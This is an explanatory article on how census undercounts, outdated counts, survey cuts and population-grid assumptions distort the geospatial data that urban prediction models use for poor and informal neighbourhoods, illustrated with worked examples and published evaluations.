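# How Inequality and Missing Data Enter the Geospatial Layers Used by Urban Prediction Models

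## What the data layers are and how urban models use them

An urban prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates an unmeasured or future quantity for each part of a city, such as the number of residents, their income, the amount of crime or the demand for a clinic in twenty years. Governments and aid agencies use these estimates to decide where to build, spend or inspect. The models use geospatial layers, which are datasets that give a value or a category for each place on a map. Most of the layers come from censuses, satellites and administrative records, which tend to have less data on poor areas. Tan, Wang and colleagues note in their review of the field, *Poverty Mapping* (2026), that censuses and surveys often have the fewest observations in the most deprived places.

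### The main kinds of layer

A layer is either raster or vector. *Spatial Data*, a guide from the University of British Columbia Library, describes a raster layer as a grid of pixels, which suits things that vary continuously, such as temperature. A vector layer consists of points, lines and polygons, which in the guide's Vancouver example represent restaurants, streets and neighbourhood boundaries. Because every layer has coordinates, mapping software can lay one over another, which a University of Twente textbook presents as the way to study combinations of phenomena. A planner can count the restaurants inside a neighbourhood's boundary or average the brightness of the pixels there. Doing this for every neighbourhood and layer produces a table with one row per neighbourhood, and many urban models start from such a table.

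Census counts are the oldest of these layers. A census gives the number of residents that enumerators recorded in each small area, and often their income or housing. The counts become outdated between rounds. Brazil normally holds a census every ten years, but budget problems and then the pandemic delayed the round after 2010 until 2022. That round cost about US$445 million (Kinney, Workman and colleagues, 2026, *Crowd-Sourced Geographies of Income*). Enumerators also miss some residents and count others twice or wrongly. The undercount is the share of residents they miss, minus the share they count twice or wrongly.

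A population grid gives an estimated number of people for each small square of land. Producers usually start from the census total for a larger area and spread it over the squares, often using other layers that indicate where people live. In *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale*, Zhang, Cleary and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such layers as predictors of population in Brazil, Nigeria and the United States. Night-time lights and measures of building volume, density and surface carried most of the information. Land cover, terrain and climate mostly added less, though the estimates were too noisy for a firm ranking. A population grid is therefore the output of a model, and an error in the census or in a building layer can pass through it into any urban model that uses the grid.

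Night-time lights are satellite measurements of light emitted from the ground after dark. Tan and colleagues give the current American instrument's resolution as roughly 750 metres, so one pixel can cover a whole small settlement and part of the adjacent suburb.

Settlement layers map built-up land or individual buildings, usually from satellite images whose resolution varies widely. *Satellite-Based Human Settlement Datasets Inadequately Detect Refugee Settlements* (Van Den Hoek and Friedrich, 2021) compares several of these layers. The World Settlement Footprint uses radar and optical images from 2014 and 2015 to mark each 10-metre square of the globe as settled or not. The High Resolution Settlement Layer is made from commercial images with pixels half a metre wide. Some producers publish a settlement layer and a population grid together. The Global Human Settlement Layer, for instance,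 includes GHS-BUILT-S, which gives the built-up area in each cell, and GHS-POP, which gives the number of residents.

Administrative records are data that governments produce in the course of their work, such as property registers, welfare rolls, police reports, complaints to the council, and zoning maps, which set what owners may build in each part of a city. Their coverage depends on which people the agency has contact with. Officials continually update Brazil's Cadastro Único, a registry of low-income families, but it includes only families that outreach has found. Kinney and colleagues point out that the neediest families can be missing where outreach is weak.

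### From layers to a prediction

Some quantities, such as socioeconomic status, cannot be measured directly, so analysts must infer them from something observable (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019, *Measurement and Fairness*). A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest, as brightness does for income. A label is the measured value that analysts train a model to predict. Reference data are independent measurements, usually from fieldwork, used to check a layer or a prediction.

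The São Paulo study by Kinney and colleagues shows how these parts fit together. Its units are the city's 26,625 census sectors, and its layer is Google Maps. For each sector, the researchers retrieved up to 60 shops, clinics, churches and other places within 2 km of the sector's centre and counted them by type, which gave 386 counts per sector. The label is the average monthly income of household heads in the 2022 census. The researchers compressed the 386 counts into 50 combined scores and fitted a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Churches and bars were associated with low income, while doctors and dentists were associated with high income.

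The researchers tested the model on 3,550 sectors set aside in two stripes across the city. They also dropped all other sectors within 3 km of the stripes, because neighbouring sectors share many of the same shops and testing right beside the training data would overstate the model's accuracy. On the set-aside sectors, the model explained about 65% of the variation in the logarithm of income. It overestimated income in the poorest sectors and underestimated it in the richest, a pattern known as shrinkage toward the mean. The researchers suggest that one reason is that Google Maps lists few places in poor, thinly built areas, which leaves the model with little data there.

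Like many urban models, this one was tested on data from the same source as its training labels. The incomes in the set-aside sectors also come from the census, so the 65% measures agreement with the census. If the census had missed the poorest households in some sectors, the model would reproduce the error, and the error would be scored as correct. Only reference data from outside the census could reveal it.

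Where no usable census of income or wealth exists, labels usually come from household surveys. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) uses 37 rounds of the Demographic and Health Surveys, an international survey programme, from 25 African countries. The surveys cover about 16,600 clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and the label is the cluster's average score on a wealth index from 0 to 100. To make a satellite poverty map, an analyst matches each cluster to the layers around its coordinates, fits the model, and applies it to places that no interviewer visited. The survey programme randomly shifts the coordinates of urban clusters by up to 2 km to protect respondents. In a dense city, that is enough to assign the wealth score of an informal settlement (a neighbourhood built without legal title or planning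 permission, often dense and poorly served) to the planned suburb next to it.

A label can itself be a proxy. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility*, predict household income, population density and crime for small census areas in Boston, Chicago and New York. Because nobody observes all crime, analysts use substitutes, and Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give arrests as an example. A model with arrests as its label predicts where police will make arrests.

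Some newer models replace the hand-picked layers with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a large model computes for each place from many sources. Zhang and colleagues tested an embedding that combines search trends, map activity, weather and air quality. Compared with the 23 conventional layers, it cut the unexplained variation in population by a median of 20%, and it tended to help most where the conventional layers described settlement poorly. When the researchers grouped small American areas into counties, the conventional layers performed better. Embeddings are also harder to check, because their individual numbers, unlike a column called "built-up area", can't be compared with what is on the ground.

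### What planners do with the results

Urban models commonly use these layers to choose sites for clinics, often with a forecast of population growth. For Bandung in Indonesia, *Reducing healthcare access inequities in West Java through forecasting and location-allocation models* projects about 3.66 million residents in 2045 and converts them into 60,294 clinic visits a day. An optimisation model then chooses among 279 possible sites, 188 of which already have a working facility. The version that aims to cover the most patients opens 44 new centres and closes nine existing ones. These results depend on the population figure, so an error in it would change where the model places clinics.

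*Spatial epidemiology of tuberculosis diagnostic delays, healthcare access disparities, and socioeconomic inequities* selected six sites for new health facilities in Nairobi, mainly in Kibra, Mathare and Korogocho, which had 72.1% of the patients diagnosed late. The model estimated need from the distribution of tuberculosis cases, which leaves out patients whom no clinic ever diagnosed.

Aid agencies use maps of predicted poverty to choose which areas receive money. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, list Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi among the countries where social assistance has relied on such maps.

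Estimating flood exposure takes less modelling. An analyst overlays a flood outline on a population grid and adds up the people in the squares it covers. *EuroFlood* (2026) applies this method to the western European floods of July 2021 and estimates that 6,377 residents and 1.3 km² of built-up surface were within the 503 km² that satellites recorded as flooded. These figures are lower bounds because the satellites missed some of the flooding. Near Liège, the water rose and receded before a suitable satellite pass, so the archive shows no flood in a district of 16,705 buildings. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026) uses GHS-POP and GHS-BUILT-S in a similar way for floods and landslides in Kerala and Nepal, with road density as a third measure of exposure.

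### Unequal cities, unequal errors and missing places

Suresh and Guttag argue that "biased data", a common explanation when a model treats poor neighbourhoods badly, covers too many different faults to help anyone fix them. They give the example of two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector fails more often on women, and it improves after she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates female job candidates low. He also collects more data, but nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings that stand in for ability and the new records contain the same kind of ratings. Map layers need similar care, and three situations are worth distinguishing.

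A data layer can be accurate and still record inequality. The Social Justice Coalition, a campaign group in Cape Town, describes a map of the city's public lighting on which ordinary street lights serve nearly all streets in better-off areas, while the township of Khayelitsha depends mostly on floodlights on high masts. If that account is accurate, a more careful survey of lamps would produce the same map. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, a concern about the state of the world that persists even with perfect measurement. A model that treats existing lamps as a sign of where lighting belongs would send more of them to streets that are already lit. The remedy is to change what the model predicts, or the rule that turns predictions into spending, for example by ranking streets by how far their lighting falls below a standard.

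Differential error is measurement error whose size or direction differs between groups, such as rich and poor areas. If a census missed 5% of residents everywhere, each neighbourhood's share of the city's population would still be correct, but if the error varied from place to place, the shares would be wrong too. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) reports that GHS-POP puts too many people in the central zones of Mexican cities and too few in distant and peri-urban zones, where the errors are also larger. The paper compares areas by distance from the centre, not by income, so the error falls on poor people only to the extent that they live at the edge. The remedy is to measure the error separately for each kind of area against reference data, then adjust the layer or switch to a better one. More data from the same source would repeat the error.

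A place can also be missing from a layer entirely. Van Den Hoek and Friedrich checked four settlement layers against 30 refugee settlements in Uganda, and the World Settlement Footprint missed eight of them completely. This is partly because some settlements are newer than the images and partly because the dwellings are small. The median dwelling covers 25 square metres, a quarter of a 10-metre square. The omission is hard to notice from the layer alone because a missing settlement appears as empty land with a value of zero, and a model treats that zero as a measurement. Reweighting or rescaling cannot correct it, because any multiple of zero is zero. Someone has to add the settlement using fieldwork or another map.

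The BBC's *Audio slideshow* describes Nairobi's Kibera as a blank spot on official maps until young people living there mapped it. Gaps like this can also make a population look larger than it is. Desgroppes and Taupin, in *Kibera*, report a 2009 ground survey that put the settlement at about 200,000 people, when circulating figures ran from 700,000 to a million.

One layer can have several of these faults at once. A low number for a poor neighbourhood may mean that the neighbourhood has little of what is being measured, that the instrument underestimates it there, or that nobody collected data there. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the layer with reference data separately for richer and poorer areas.

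### An invented example: Hillside and Creekside

This example uses an invented census district with two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Creekside, each with 60,000 residents. Hillside is planned, and Creekside is an informal settlement with a quarter as much built-up land. The city's planners have the census counts but do not know the true populations.

| | Hillside | Creekside |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of neighbourhood | Planned | Informal |
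| True population | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Built-up land | 6 km² | 1.5 km² |
| Census count | 57,000 | 45,000 |

The city wants one clinic for every 10,000 people.

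## Checking who the census missed and how old the count is

Going by the census, the city's rule gives Hillside 5.7 clinics and Creekside 4.5. Both need six.

The error passes into population grids and other layers. Per-person rates use the census count as their denominator. If Creekside has nine doctors, the census count gives two per 10,000 people when the true figure is 1.5. Household surveys usually sample areas from census lists, so interviewers never reach a settlement that is not on the list. Satellite images of buildings or lights do not depend on the census, but analysts often use census labels to train the models that estimate population or income from those images.

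### Measuring the undercount with a second count

To estimate how many people a census missed, statistical offices run a post-enumeration survey, an independent recount in a sample of places soon after the census. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes the American version. Staff list the addresses in sampled blocks, interview the people living there, and try to match each person to a census record. They make the address list from scratch because a home missing from the census list, such as a converted garage, would otherwise be missing from the recount too.

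The calculation, called dual-system estimation, uses three numbers: C, the people the census counted correctly; P, the people the survey found; and M, the people who appear in both. Suppose the census counted 4,500 people in one part of Creekside. Survey staff visit some of the homes there and find 1,000 people, 750 of whom match a census record. The census therefore reached 75% of the people in the survey. If it reached the same share of everybody else, then 4,500 is 75% of the true population N:

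N = C × P / M = 4,500 × 1,000 / 750 = 6,000

The census missed 1,500 of 6,000 people, an undercount of 25%.

Some census records are duplicates or mistakes, and statisticians have to remove them from C. If 300 of the 4,500 records were duplicates, C would be 4,200, N would be 5,600 and the net undercount would be about 20%. Staff can also fail to match someone who is in both counts, perhaps because of a misspelled name. If there were no duplicates but staff missed 50 matches, M would fall to 700 and the estimated undercount would rise to 30%.

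The formula also fills in a group that nobody observed:

| | Found by the survey | Not found by the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the census | 750 | 3,750 | 4,500 |
| Not in the census | 250 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The 1,250 people in neither count are inferred. Most of them live in homes that the survey did not visit, and the formula assumes that the census missed people at the same rate there as in the homes it did visit. This requires the two counts to be independent, meaning that people missed by one are no more likely to be missed by the other. But some people avoid both. If another 500 residents rent rooms that their landlords hide from every official, the true population is 6,500 and the true undercount is about 31%, but the three inputs don't change and the formula still gives 6,000. Statisticians reduce the problem by making separate estimates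 for groups such as renters and owners, but this doesn't help with people who are hard to find within each group.

In the United States, demographic analysis provides a partial check. It estimates the national population from births, deaths, migration and, for older people, enrolment in the Medicare health programme, and it hardly depends on the census. For children under five, it put the 2020 undercount at 5.4%, while the post-enumeration survey put it at 2.79%. One would expect the survey's figure to be lower if parents who leave a baby off the census form also fail to mention the baby to the survey interviewer. Demographic analysis can't check a city's count, because nobody measures moves between places accurately enough.

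### What the 2020 American survey found

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports a national undercount of 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Errors for particular groups were much larger but mostly cancelled each other out.

| Group | 2010 | 2020 | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
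| Black | 2.06% undercount | 3.30% undercount | No |
| Hispanic | 1.54% undercount | 4.99% undercount | Yes |
| American Indian and Alaska Native, on reservations | 4.88% undercount | 5.64% undercount | No |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.83% overcount | 1.64% overcount | Yes |
| Asian | 0.00% | 2.62% overcount | Yes |

The census undercounted renters by 1.48% and overcounted homeowners by 0.43%, much as in 2010. The survey's estimate of the undercount of children under five rose from 0.72% in 2010 to 2.79%. The Bureau did not publish rates by income, so renting is the closest proxy for poverty in these results.

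These are net rates, so they don't show how many people the census missed. According to the National Academies, the 2020 census had no correct record for 10.2% of Black residents and 10.5% of Hispanic residents, compared with 3.5% of non-Hispanic White residents. Duplicates, and records that the Bureau filled in statistically for people it knew little about, offset much of this in the net rates. That may be good enough for a national total but often isn't for a map, because a student counted a second time at a parent's house in the suburbs doesn't correct the count on the block where enumerators missed a tenant.

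The 2020 survey was also weaker than the 2010 one. Interviewers could not complete interviews at 16.8% of occupied addresses, up from 3.6% in 2010, and the pandemic delayed some interviews until nearly a year after census day, when people had to remember where they had been living. The standard errors were generally 60–80% larger, and they cover only sampling error, not matching mistakes or a lack of independence between the survey and the census. The direction of the main differences is probably right, since the 2010 survey found a similar pattern, but the estimates are not precise to two decimal places.

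Elsewhere the errors can be far larger. South Africa's own post-enumeration survey indicated that its 2022 census missed up to 31% of the population (Espey, Tatem and Thomson, in *Disappearing people*), so the 25% invented for Creekside is plausible. Censuses also miss people who are not poor. WorldPop, a population-mapping research group, lists gated communities and high-rise buildings in *Counting Everyone* (2026) among the places that enumerators struggle to enter, along with conflict zones and difficult terrain.

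### Why a national rate does not fit a neighbourhood

The 4.99% undercount of Hispanic residents is a national average, and omissions tend to cluster, so dividing a neighbourhood's count of 2,000 Hispanic residents by 0.9501 to get 2,105 may give the wrong number. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025), people can be hard to count because their homes are missing from the address list, they move often, they distrust the government, or they don't speak the enumerator's language. Several of these reasons can apply to one apartment block and to none of its neighbours. If 20 equally large neighbourhoods have an average undercount of 5%, the census could have missed 30% of residents in one and about 3.7% in each of the others. Correcting every count for a 5% undercount would then leave 19 estimates about 1.4% too high and one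 about 26% too low.

A national rate can be a poor guide to individual states. Florida and Texas, which have large Hispanic populations, had undercounts of 3.48% and 1.92%. California's population is 39% Hispanic, but its estimated error was not statistically significant, and New York, which is 19% Hispanic, had an overcount of 3.44%. These state figures come from a national statistical model that includes the state as one variable, so the National Academies advises caution in citing them. The Bureau did not publish 2020 estimates for counties or cities because they were too uncertain.

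An analyst can still check what share of households in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, answered the census on their own. The survey found more omissions in tracts where this share was low, including tracts with mostly Black or Hispanic residents. About 97% of records were correct when households replied on paper or with the code mailed to them, compared with 87% when a neighbour or landlord answered for them. A low share is a reason to look for other reference data before trusting the count, though it does not measure the size of the undercount.

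### Small samples and deliberate noise

A different problem affects income, education and rent, which many countries measure with sample surveys. Even if every household is equally likely to take part, a small sample can differ by chance from the area it represents. For a simple random sample of n households, the standard error of the share p that is poor is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 30% of households are poor and interviewers visit 25, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from roughly 12% to 48%. Quadrupling the sample to 100 households halves the error and narrows the range to 21% to 39%.

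When a city ranks its neighbourhoods, the areas with the fewest interviews tend to fill both ends of the list, since chance moves their estimates furthest. Estimates are noisier for the same reason where fewer people agree to an interview, and they may also be biased if the people who refuse differ from those who take part. Statistical offices often pool several years of interviews, as the American Community Survey does for its five-year figures, which reduces the noise but mixes old conditions with new ones. They can also use a model that draws on data from similar places, though this pulls estimates for unusual neighbourhoods toward typical values. The cluster averages used as labels for poverty maps contain sampling error too.

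Some of the noise in US small-area counts is deliberate. The law bars the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify a person, and a detailed table for a block with six residents can come close to that. For 2020 the Bureau adopted a method based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published figures can reveal about any one person. The Bureau adds random numbers to the counts, then adjusts them so that no count is negative and the blocks add up to the totals for larger areas. State population totals and the number of housing units in each block contain no noise, but block population counts do.

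Adjusting the noisy counts can introduce a bias even though the noise averages zero. Suppose the noise is either +2 or −2 with equal probability. A block with 20 members of some group gets 22 or 18, which averages 20. A block with none gets 2 or −2, and the adjustment turns −2 into 0, so its average is 1. Because the total for the larger area is fixed, other blocks lose those people. The adjustment therefore tends to add people where a group is absent or rare and remove them from where it is concentrated.

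Evidence on whether the noise added to census counts for privacy harms some groups more than others has changed as the method has. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, found that a trial version tended to undercount racially mixed voting precincts. The Bureau then reduced the noise. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods*, found that the raw noisy counts were especially poor for Hispanic and multiracial people, but that the Bureau's adjustment of those counts removed most of the noise. This left accuracy similar to that of the earlier method, which swapped some households' records between areas. They judged the errors to be generally no larger than the census's other errors, though substantial for places with few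 people. For an urban model, the sensible response is to combine blocks into larger units. This does not reduce the undercount, because the counts for most blocks in a hard-to-count area are wrong in the same direction.

### How old the count is

Even an accurate census goes out of date, and it does so faster in some districts than in others. Suppose a city has two districts that each had 50,000 residents 20 years ago. If the city has grown by 3% a year, an analyst might multiply both counts by 1.81 and get about 90,000 each. But if the old centre has grown by 1% a year and the edge by 4.5%, their populations are now about 61,000 and 120,000. The projected city total is right, but the projection leaves out a quarter of the people at the edge and adds about 29,000 too many to the centre. New informal settlements often grow at the edge, and an old count includes none of their residents.

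Nigeria held its last census in 2006, so any population grid that starts from its census totals has to project them forward from that year, with the errors just described. In June 2026, allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026) reported that the next one remained uncertain, and in July it still had no date. Intelpoint's *Twelve African countries have gone at least a decade...* (2026) also lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, last counted in 1984, and Somalia, whose government never released the results of its 1986 census. Donors have committed US$200 million to a new Congolese census, but fieldwork had not begun by July. The list is getting shorter, though. Guinea-Bissau published preliminary results that month, and enumerators were at work in Cameroon and Chad.

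Census coverage fell worldwide in the most recent round, which ran from 2015 to 2024. The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA, 2026) reports that participating countries were home to 85% of the world's people, down from 93% in the previous round, and that 35 countries held no census. According to Espey and colleagues, 24 countries that held a census, with about a quarter of the world's population, had not published their results by July 2024. The 85% also includes everyone in a participating country, whether or not an enumerator reached them. WorldPop's *From Missing Censuses to Smarter Decisions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the geographer Andrew Tatem estimated that the latest round did not count around one-third of the world's population. The article doesn't give the calculation, so the figure is hard to reconcile with UNFPA's. The UN Economic Commission for Africa also estimates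 that one in three people in Africa were not counted, which includes both people whom censuses missed and those in countries that held none.

Projections can be too high as well as too low. Tatem and Espey (2025) point out in *Global population data is in crisis* that Paraguay's latest census found a population one-fifth smaller than previously thought. A government that had built one school per 5,000 projected residents would have built 25% more schools than its rule required.

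Malawi's statistical office is preparing its 2028 census with geospatial layers, including modelled household numbers and automatically drawn enumeration areas. It expects to cut mapping costs from about US$6 million to US$2 million and preparation from four years to two. Lower costs should lead to more frequent censuses. However, if the population estimates used to draw these areas omit a settlement, the office may send too few enumerators there and repeat the omission in the new census. Field checks of apparently empty areas would guard against this.

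### The interruption of the Demographic and Health Surveys

Between censuses, and in countries without them, much of what governments know about poor households comes from surveys. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are the usual source of wealth labels for satellite poverty maps. The United States was their main funder for four decades, until it cancelled a US$236.8 million contract due to run until 2029. The DHS Program dates the end of American support to February 2025, though some accounts say January. The cancellation halted more than two dozen active surveys (Jerving, 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). In written evidence to the British parliament, Oxford researcher Abdel Ghany (2026) puts the number affected at about 60. Until June 2025, existing users could still download data, but nobody could request access for a new project.

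In July 2025 the Gates Foundation committed US$39 million over three years to the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added US$4 million. The programme announced its relaunch in January 2026 in *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). By May it had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). The archive and the repository of spatial data remain free. But the programme has fewer staff, has paused the revision of its core questionnaire, and has dropped much of its training and technical support for poorer countries. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and a United Nations task force plans to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027.

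The labels used for poverty maps will probably get older while the satellite images stay current. Anyone who applies a model trained on a 2018 survey to 2026 images is assuming that the relation between roofs, lights and wealth has not changed. Where a country has no recent survey, the analyst has to use labels from neighbouring countries.

Losing these surveys will also make population figures less reliable, because projections from an old census need birth and death rates. PRB reports that the surveys supplied 57% of the data on child mortality and 24% of the data on fertility behind the UN's 2024 population estimates for the least developed countries.

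The cuts have affected more than one programme. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, found that 45 of 65 national statistical offices had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 in low-income countries. The losses affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six were cancelled and three in ten delayed. More than three-quarters of the affected surveys were continuing in upper-middle-income countries, but only about a third were in poorer countries. Only about half of the offices that received the questionnaire replied, so the exact shares are uncertain. Anyone checking a poverty map made after 2025 should ask which year each country's survey labels date from and which countries' labels came from elsewhere.

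## Checking where population grids place people

When the city gave Creekside 4.5 clinics, its planners had a census count for each neighbourhood. Many planners use a population grid instead because their statistical office releases counts only for larger areas. To make a top-down grid, producers divide the census total for an area among the small squares inside it. To make a bottom-up grid, they count everyone in a sample of small plots and extrapolate to the rest. Either way, they have to assume how many people live on a given piece of built-up land. In an informal settlement, a bad assumption can do more harm than the census undercount.

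### Spreading one total over two neighbourhoods

Suppose the statistical office releases a single total for the district that contains Hillside and Creekside. The producer of a top-down grid has that total and a settlement layer showing 7.5 km² of built-up land. The simplest rule gives every built-up square the same number of people:

people in a neighbourhood = district total × (its built-up land / the district's built-up land)

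If the census had counted everyone, the district total would be 120,000. Creekside has 1.5 of the district's 7.5 km² of built-up land, or a fifth, so the grid would give it 24,000 residents and Hillside 96,000. The total would be right, but the grid would place 36,000 of Creekside's residents in Hillside. It would assign both neighbourhoods 16,000 people per square kilometre of built-up land, when Creekside really has 40,000 and Hillside has 10,000.

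The actual census counted 102,000 people, and a fifth of that is 20,400. If the settlement layer also misses 0.5 km² of Creekside, the neighbourhood has 1 km² of the 7 km² that the layer shows, and the grid assigns it 14,571 residents.

| | Creekside | Hillside | Clinics for Creekside |
|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 60,000 | 60,000 | 6.0 |
| Perfect census, spread evenly | 24,000 | 96,000 | 2.4 |
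| Actual census, spread evenly | 20,400 | 81,600 | 2.0 |
| Actual census, spread evenly, 0.5 km² missing | 14,571 | 87,429 | 1.5 |

The errors remove 45,429 people from Creekside's count. Spreading people evenly accounts for 36,000 of them, the undercount for 3,600 and the settlement layer for 5,829. This split depends on the order of the errors. If the undercount comes first, it accounts for 15,000, but spreading people evenly still removes another 24,600.

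If the office had released separate counts for the two neighbourhoods, the grid would have given Creekside 45,000 people. The gap in the settlement layer would have crowded them into the remaining 1 km² without changing the neighbourhood's total. So anyone checking a top-down grid needs to know the size and year of the census areas behind it, which vary a great deal. Producers have had to use 2006 counts for whole local government areas in Nigeria, while in Kenya they had 2009 counts for much smaller sublocations.

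### Giving some land more weight

Most producers try to improve on even spreading by weighting some squares more than others. Each square then receives a share of the census area's total population in proportion to its weight. For Creekside's estimate to be correct, a hectare of its built-up land would need four times the weight of a hectare in Hillside.

GHS-POP now uses building volume as the weight, according to *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres*. This sensibly puts more people in a ten-storey block than in a bungalow, and Zhang and colleagues found volume to be among the most informative predictors of population. But volume doesn't measure crowding. If Hillside has twice as much building volume per hectare as Creekside, Creekside's share of the weights falls to one-ninth, and it gets only 13,333 people even with a perfect census. In a low-rise informal settlement,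 weighting by volume can be worse than no weighting.

WorldPop estimates its weights with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Thomson, Leasure and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* WorldPop first calculates the population density of each census area and summarises about two dozen layers there, including distance to roads, slope and night-time lights. The random forest learns how density varies with those layers and predicts a density for every 100-metre square. WorldPop then rescales the predictions so that the squares in each census area add up to that area's census count.

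The model learns from averages over census areas but has to predict for much smaller squares. The district with Hillside and Creekside enters the training data as one moderately dense place. If no census area is as dense as Creekside, the model has no example of that density. Many of the layers also vary little inside a city. Night-time lights have pixels of roughly 900 metres in this model, so a settlement and the land around it can look the same. If the model gave Creekside's land twice the weight of Hillside's, Creekside would get 40,000 people with a perfect census, which is better than 24,000 but still a third too low.

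### Counting a sample and extrapolating

Bottom-up grids are useful where the census is old or unreliable. For GRID3, a project that makes grids with governments in several African countries, enumerators in Nigeria counted everyone in plots of about three hectares. A statistical model related population density in the plots to settlement type and an existing population grid, and predicted density elsewhere.

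This method can repeat the error of spreading people evenly. Suppose enumerators visit ten one-hectare plots, placed in proportion to built-up land. Eight are in Hillside, with 100 people each, and two are in Creekside, with 400 each. The average is 160 people per hectare, and multiplying by Creekside's 150 hectares gives 24,000 people again. A model that separates informal plots from the others and applies 400 people per hectare to all of Creekside gives 60,000. A bottom-up grid therefore needs sample plots in informal settlements and a layer that distinguishes those settlements from other housing.

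Gaps in the settlement layer also affect bottom-up and top-down grids differently. If the layer misses 0.5 km² of Creekside, the better model gives the neighbourhood 40,000 people and leaves the other 20,000 out of the city's total. A top-down grid would place them in Hillside instead. Comparing a bottom-up total with the census can therefore reveal a gap that would not show up in a top-down total, provided the census is good enough for the comparison.

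WorldPop also has a simpler bottom-up tool, peanutButter, which multiplies the number of buildings by three averages. Its defaults for Nigerian cities are 71% of buildings used as homes, 1.1 households per building and 4.9 people per household, which gives 3.8 people per building. Mapping software sometimes counts a row of adjoining roofs as one building, and the tool would then assign 3.8 people to the whole row.

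### What the main grids assume

The table gives the rule behind each of the most widely used grids. The version numbers come from *Supplementary Note 1* to Thomson, Mahmoud and colleagues' newer assessment of grids in slums.

| Grid | Square | How it places people | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridded Population of the World (GPW) 4.11 | 1 km | Evenly over all land in a census area | Built-up and empty land are equally populated |
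| GHS-POP, 2023 release | 100 m | In proportion to building volume | Every cubic metre of building holds the same number of people |
| High Resolution Settlement Layer (HRSL) 1.5 | 30 m | Evenly over squares that contain a building | All such squares in a census area are equally populated |
| WorldPop, unconstrained | 100 m | By estimated weights, over all land | Patterns between census areas also hold inside them |
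| WorldPop, constrained | 100 m | By estimated weights, only over squares with buildings or built-up land | The same, and the settlement layer is complete |
| LandScan Global | 1 km | By weights that analysts adjust for each region | The user wants an average over day and night |
| GRID3 Nigeria 2.1 | 100 m | By a model fitted to sample counts | The sample covers every kind of settlement |
| peanutButter | 100 m | Buildings times average occupants | The software separates buildings, and the averages fit the area |

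The US Oak Ridge National Laboratory's LandScan grid counts people partly where they work, so its figure for a residential settlement can be low without being wrong.

The top-down grids are also not fully independent of each other. In the versions that researchers tested in 2021, GHS-POP, HRSL and WorldPop all took their census figures from GPW, so their agreement about a neighbourhood may reflect a shared error.

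### Tests against residents' own counts

The best-known test of population grids in informal settlements uses counts by residents. Slum Dwellers International, a federation of community groups, publishes profiles that give each settlement's boundary and population. In 2021, researchers compared nine grids with its profiles for Lagos, Port Harcourt and Nairobi. They used 118 of the 134 settlements, dropping those with doubtful figures.

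Every grid greatly underestimated the population. HRSL was the most accurate, but on average it had only 39% of the population that residents reported and fell short by 2,853 people per settlement. The worst grid fell short by 7,638. The four most accurate grids all placed people only in squares with buildings or settlement, although some other grids with a similar restriction did badly. For all the settlements together, Thomson and colleagues report 34% for HRSL and 11% for WorldPop's unconstrained grid. These scores are out of date, since GHS-POP, for example, then used 250-metre squares and a much coarser settlement layer than it does now.

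The residents' counts have weaknesses too. Teams mark and count every front door, ask a sample of households how many people live there, and multiply. Residents then agree on the final number at a community meeting. This method should count people who avoid officials, but the groups also use the profiles to lobby for services, which gives them a reason to prefer a high figure. The settlement outlines add more error because the researchers had to retrace them from screenshots.

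Some of the figures are hard to believe. The figure for the densest settlement in Nairobi is 34,760 people per 200-metre square, or about 1.2 square metres of ground per person, including the lanes. Only tall, very crowded tenements could hold that many people, so either the count or the outline is probably wrong.

The residents' figures would have to be about 2.5 times too high, though, to account for HRSL's average shortfall. Errors that large do occur, as in Kibera, where the figures that circulated were at least 2.5 times the 2009 ground survey's count. But the counts would have to be that far off in settlement after settlement, in three cities with different community teams. The grids very probably missed most residents of these places, but the 39% is only a rough estimate. The shortfall also varies by country. In São Paulo, a comparison with field counts found that WorldPop's unconstrained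 grid was only 6% too low for the city's slums.

A second result from the 2021 test deserves less weight. The researchers overlaid the grids on a map of slums in Lagos and found that the grids put 1–3% of the population in the mapped slums, while UN-Habitat's method gives 56%. UN-Habitat's figure includes any household that lacks adequate water, sanitation, durable materials or enough space, even outside the mapped slums. The map also missed a quarter of the Lagos settlements that residents had profiled. Some of the gap comes from the grids, but this comparison can't show how much.

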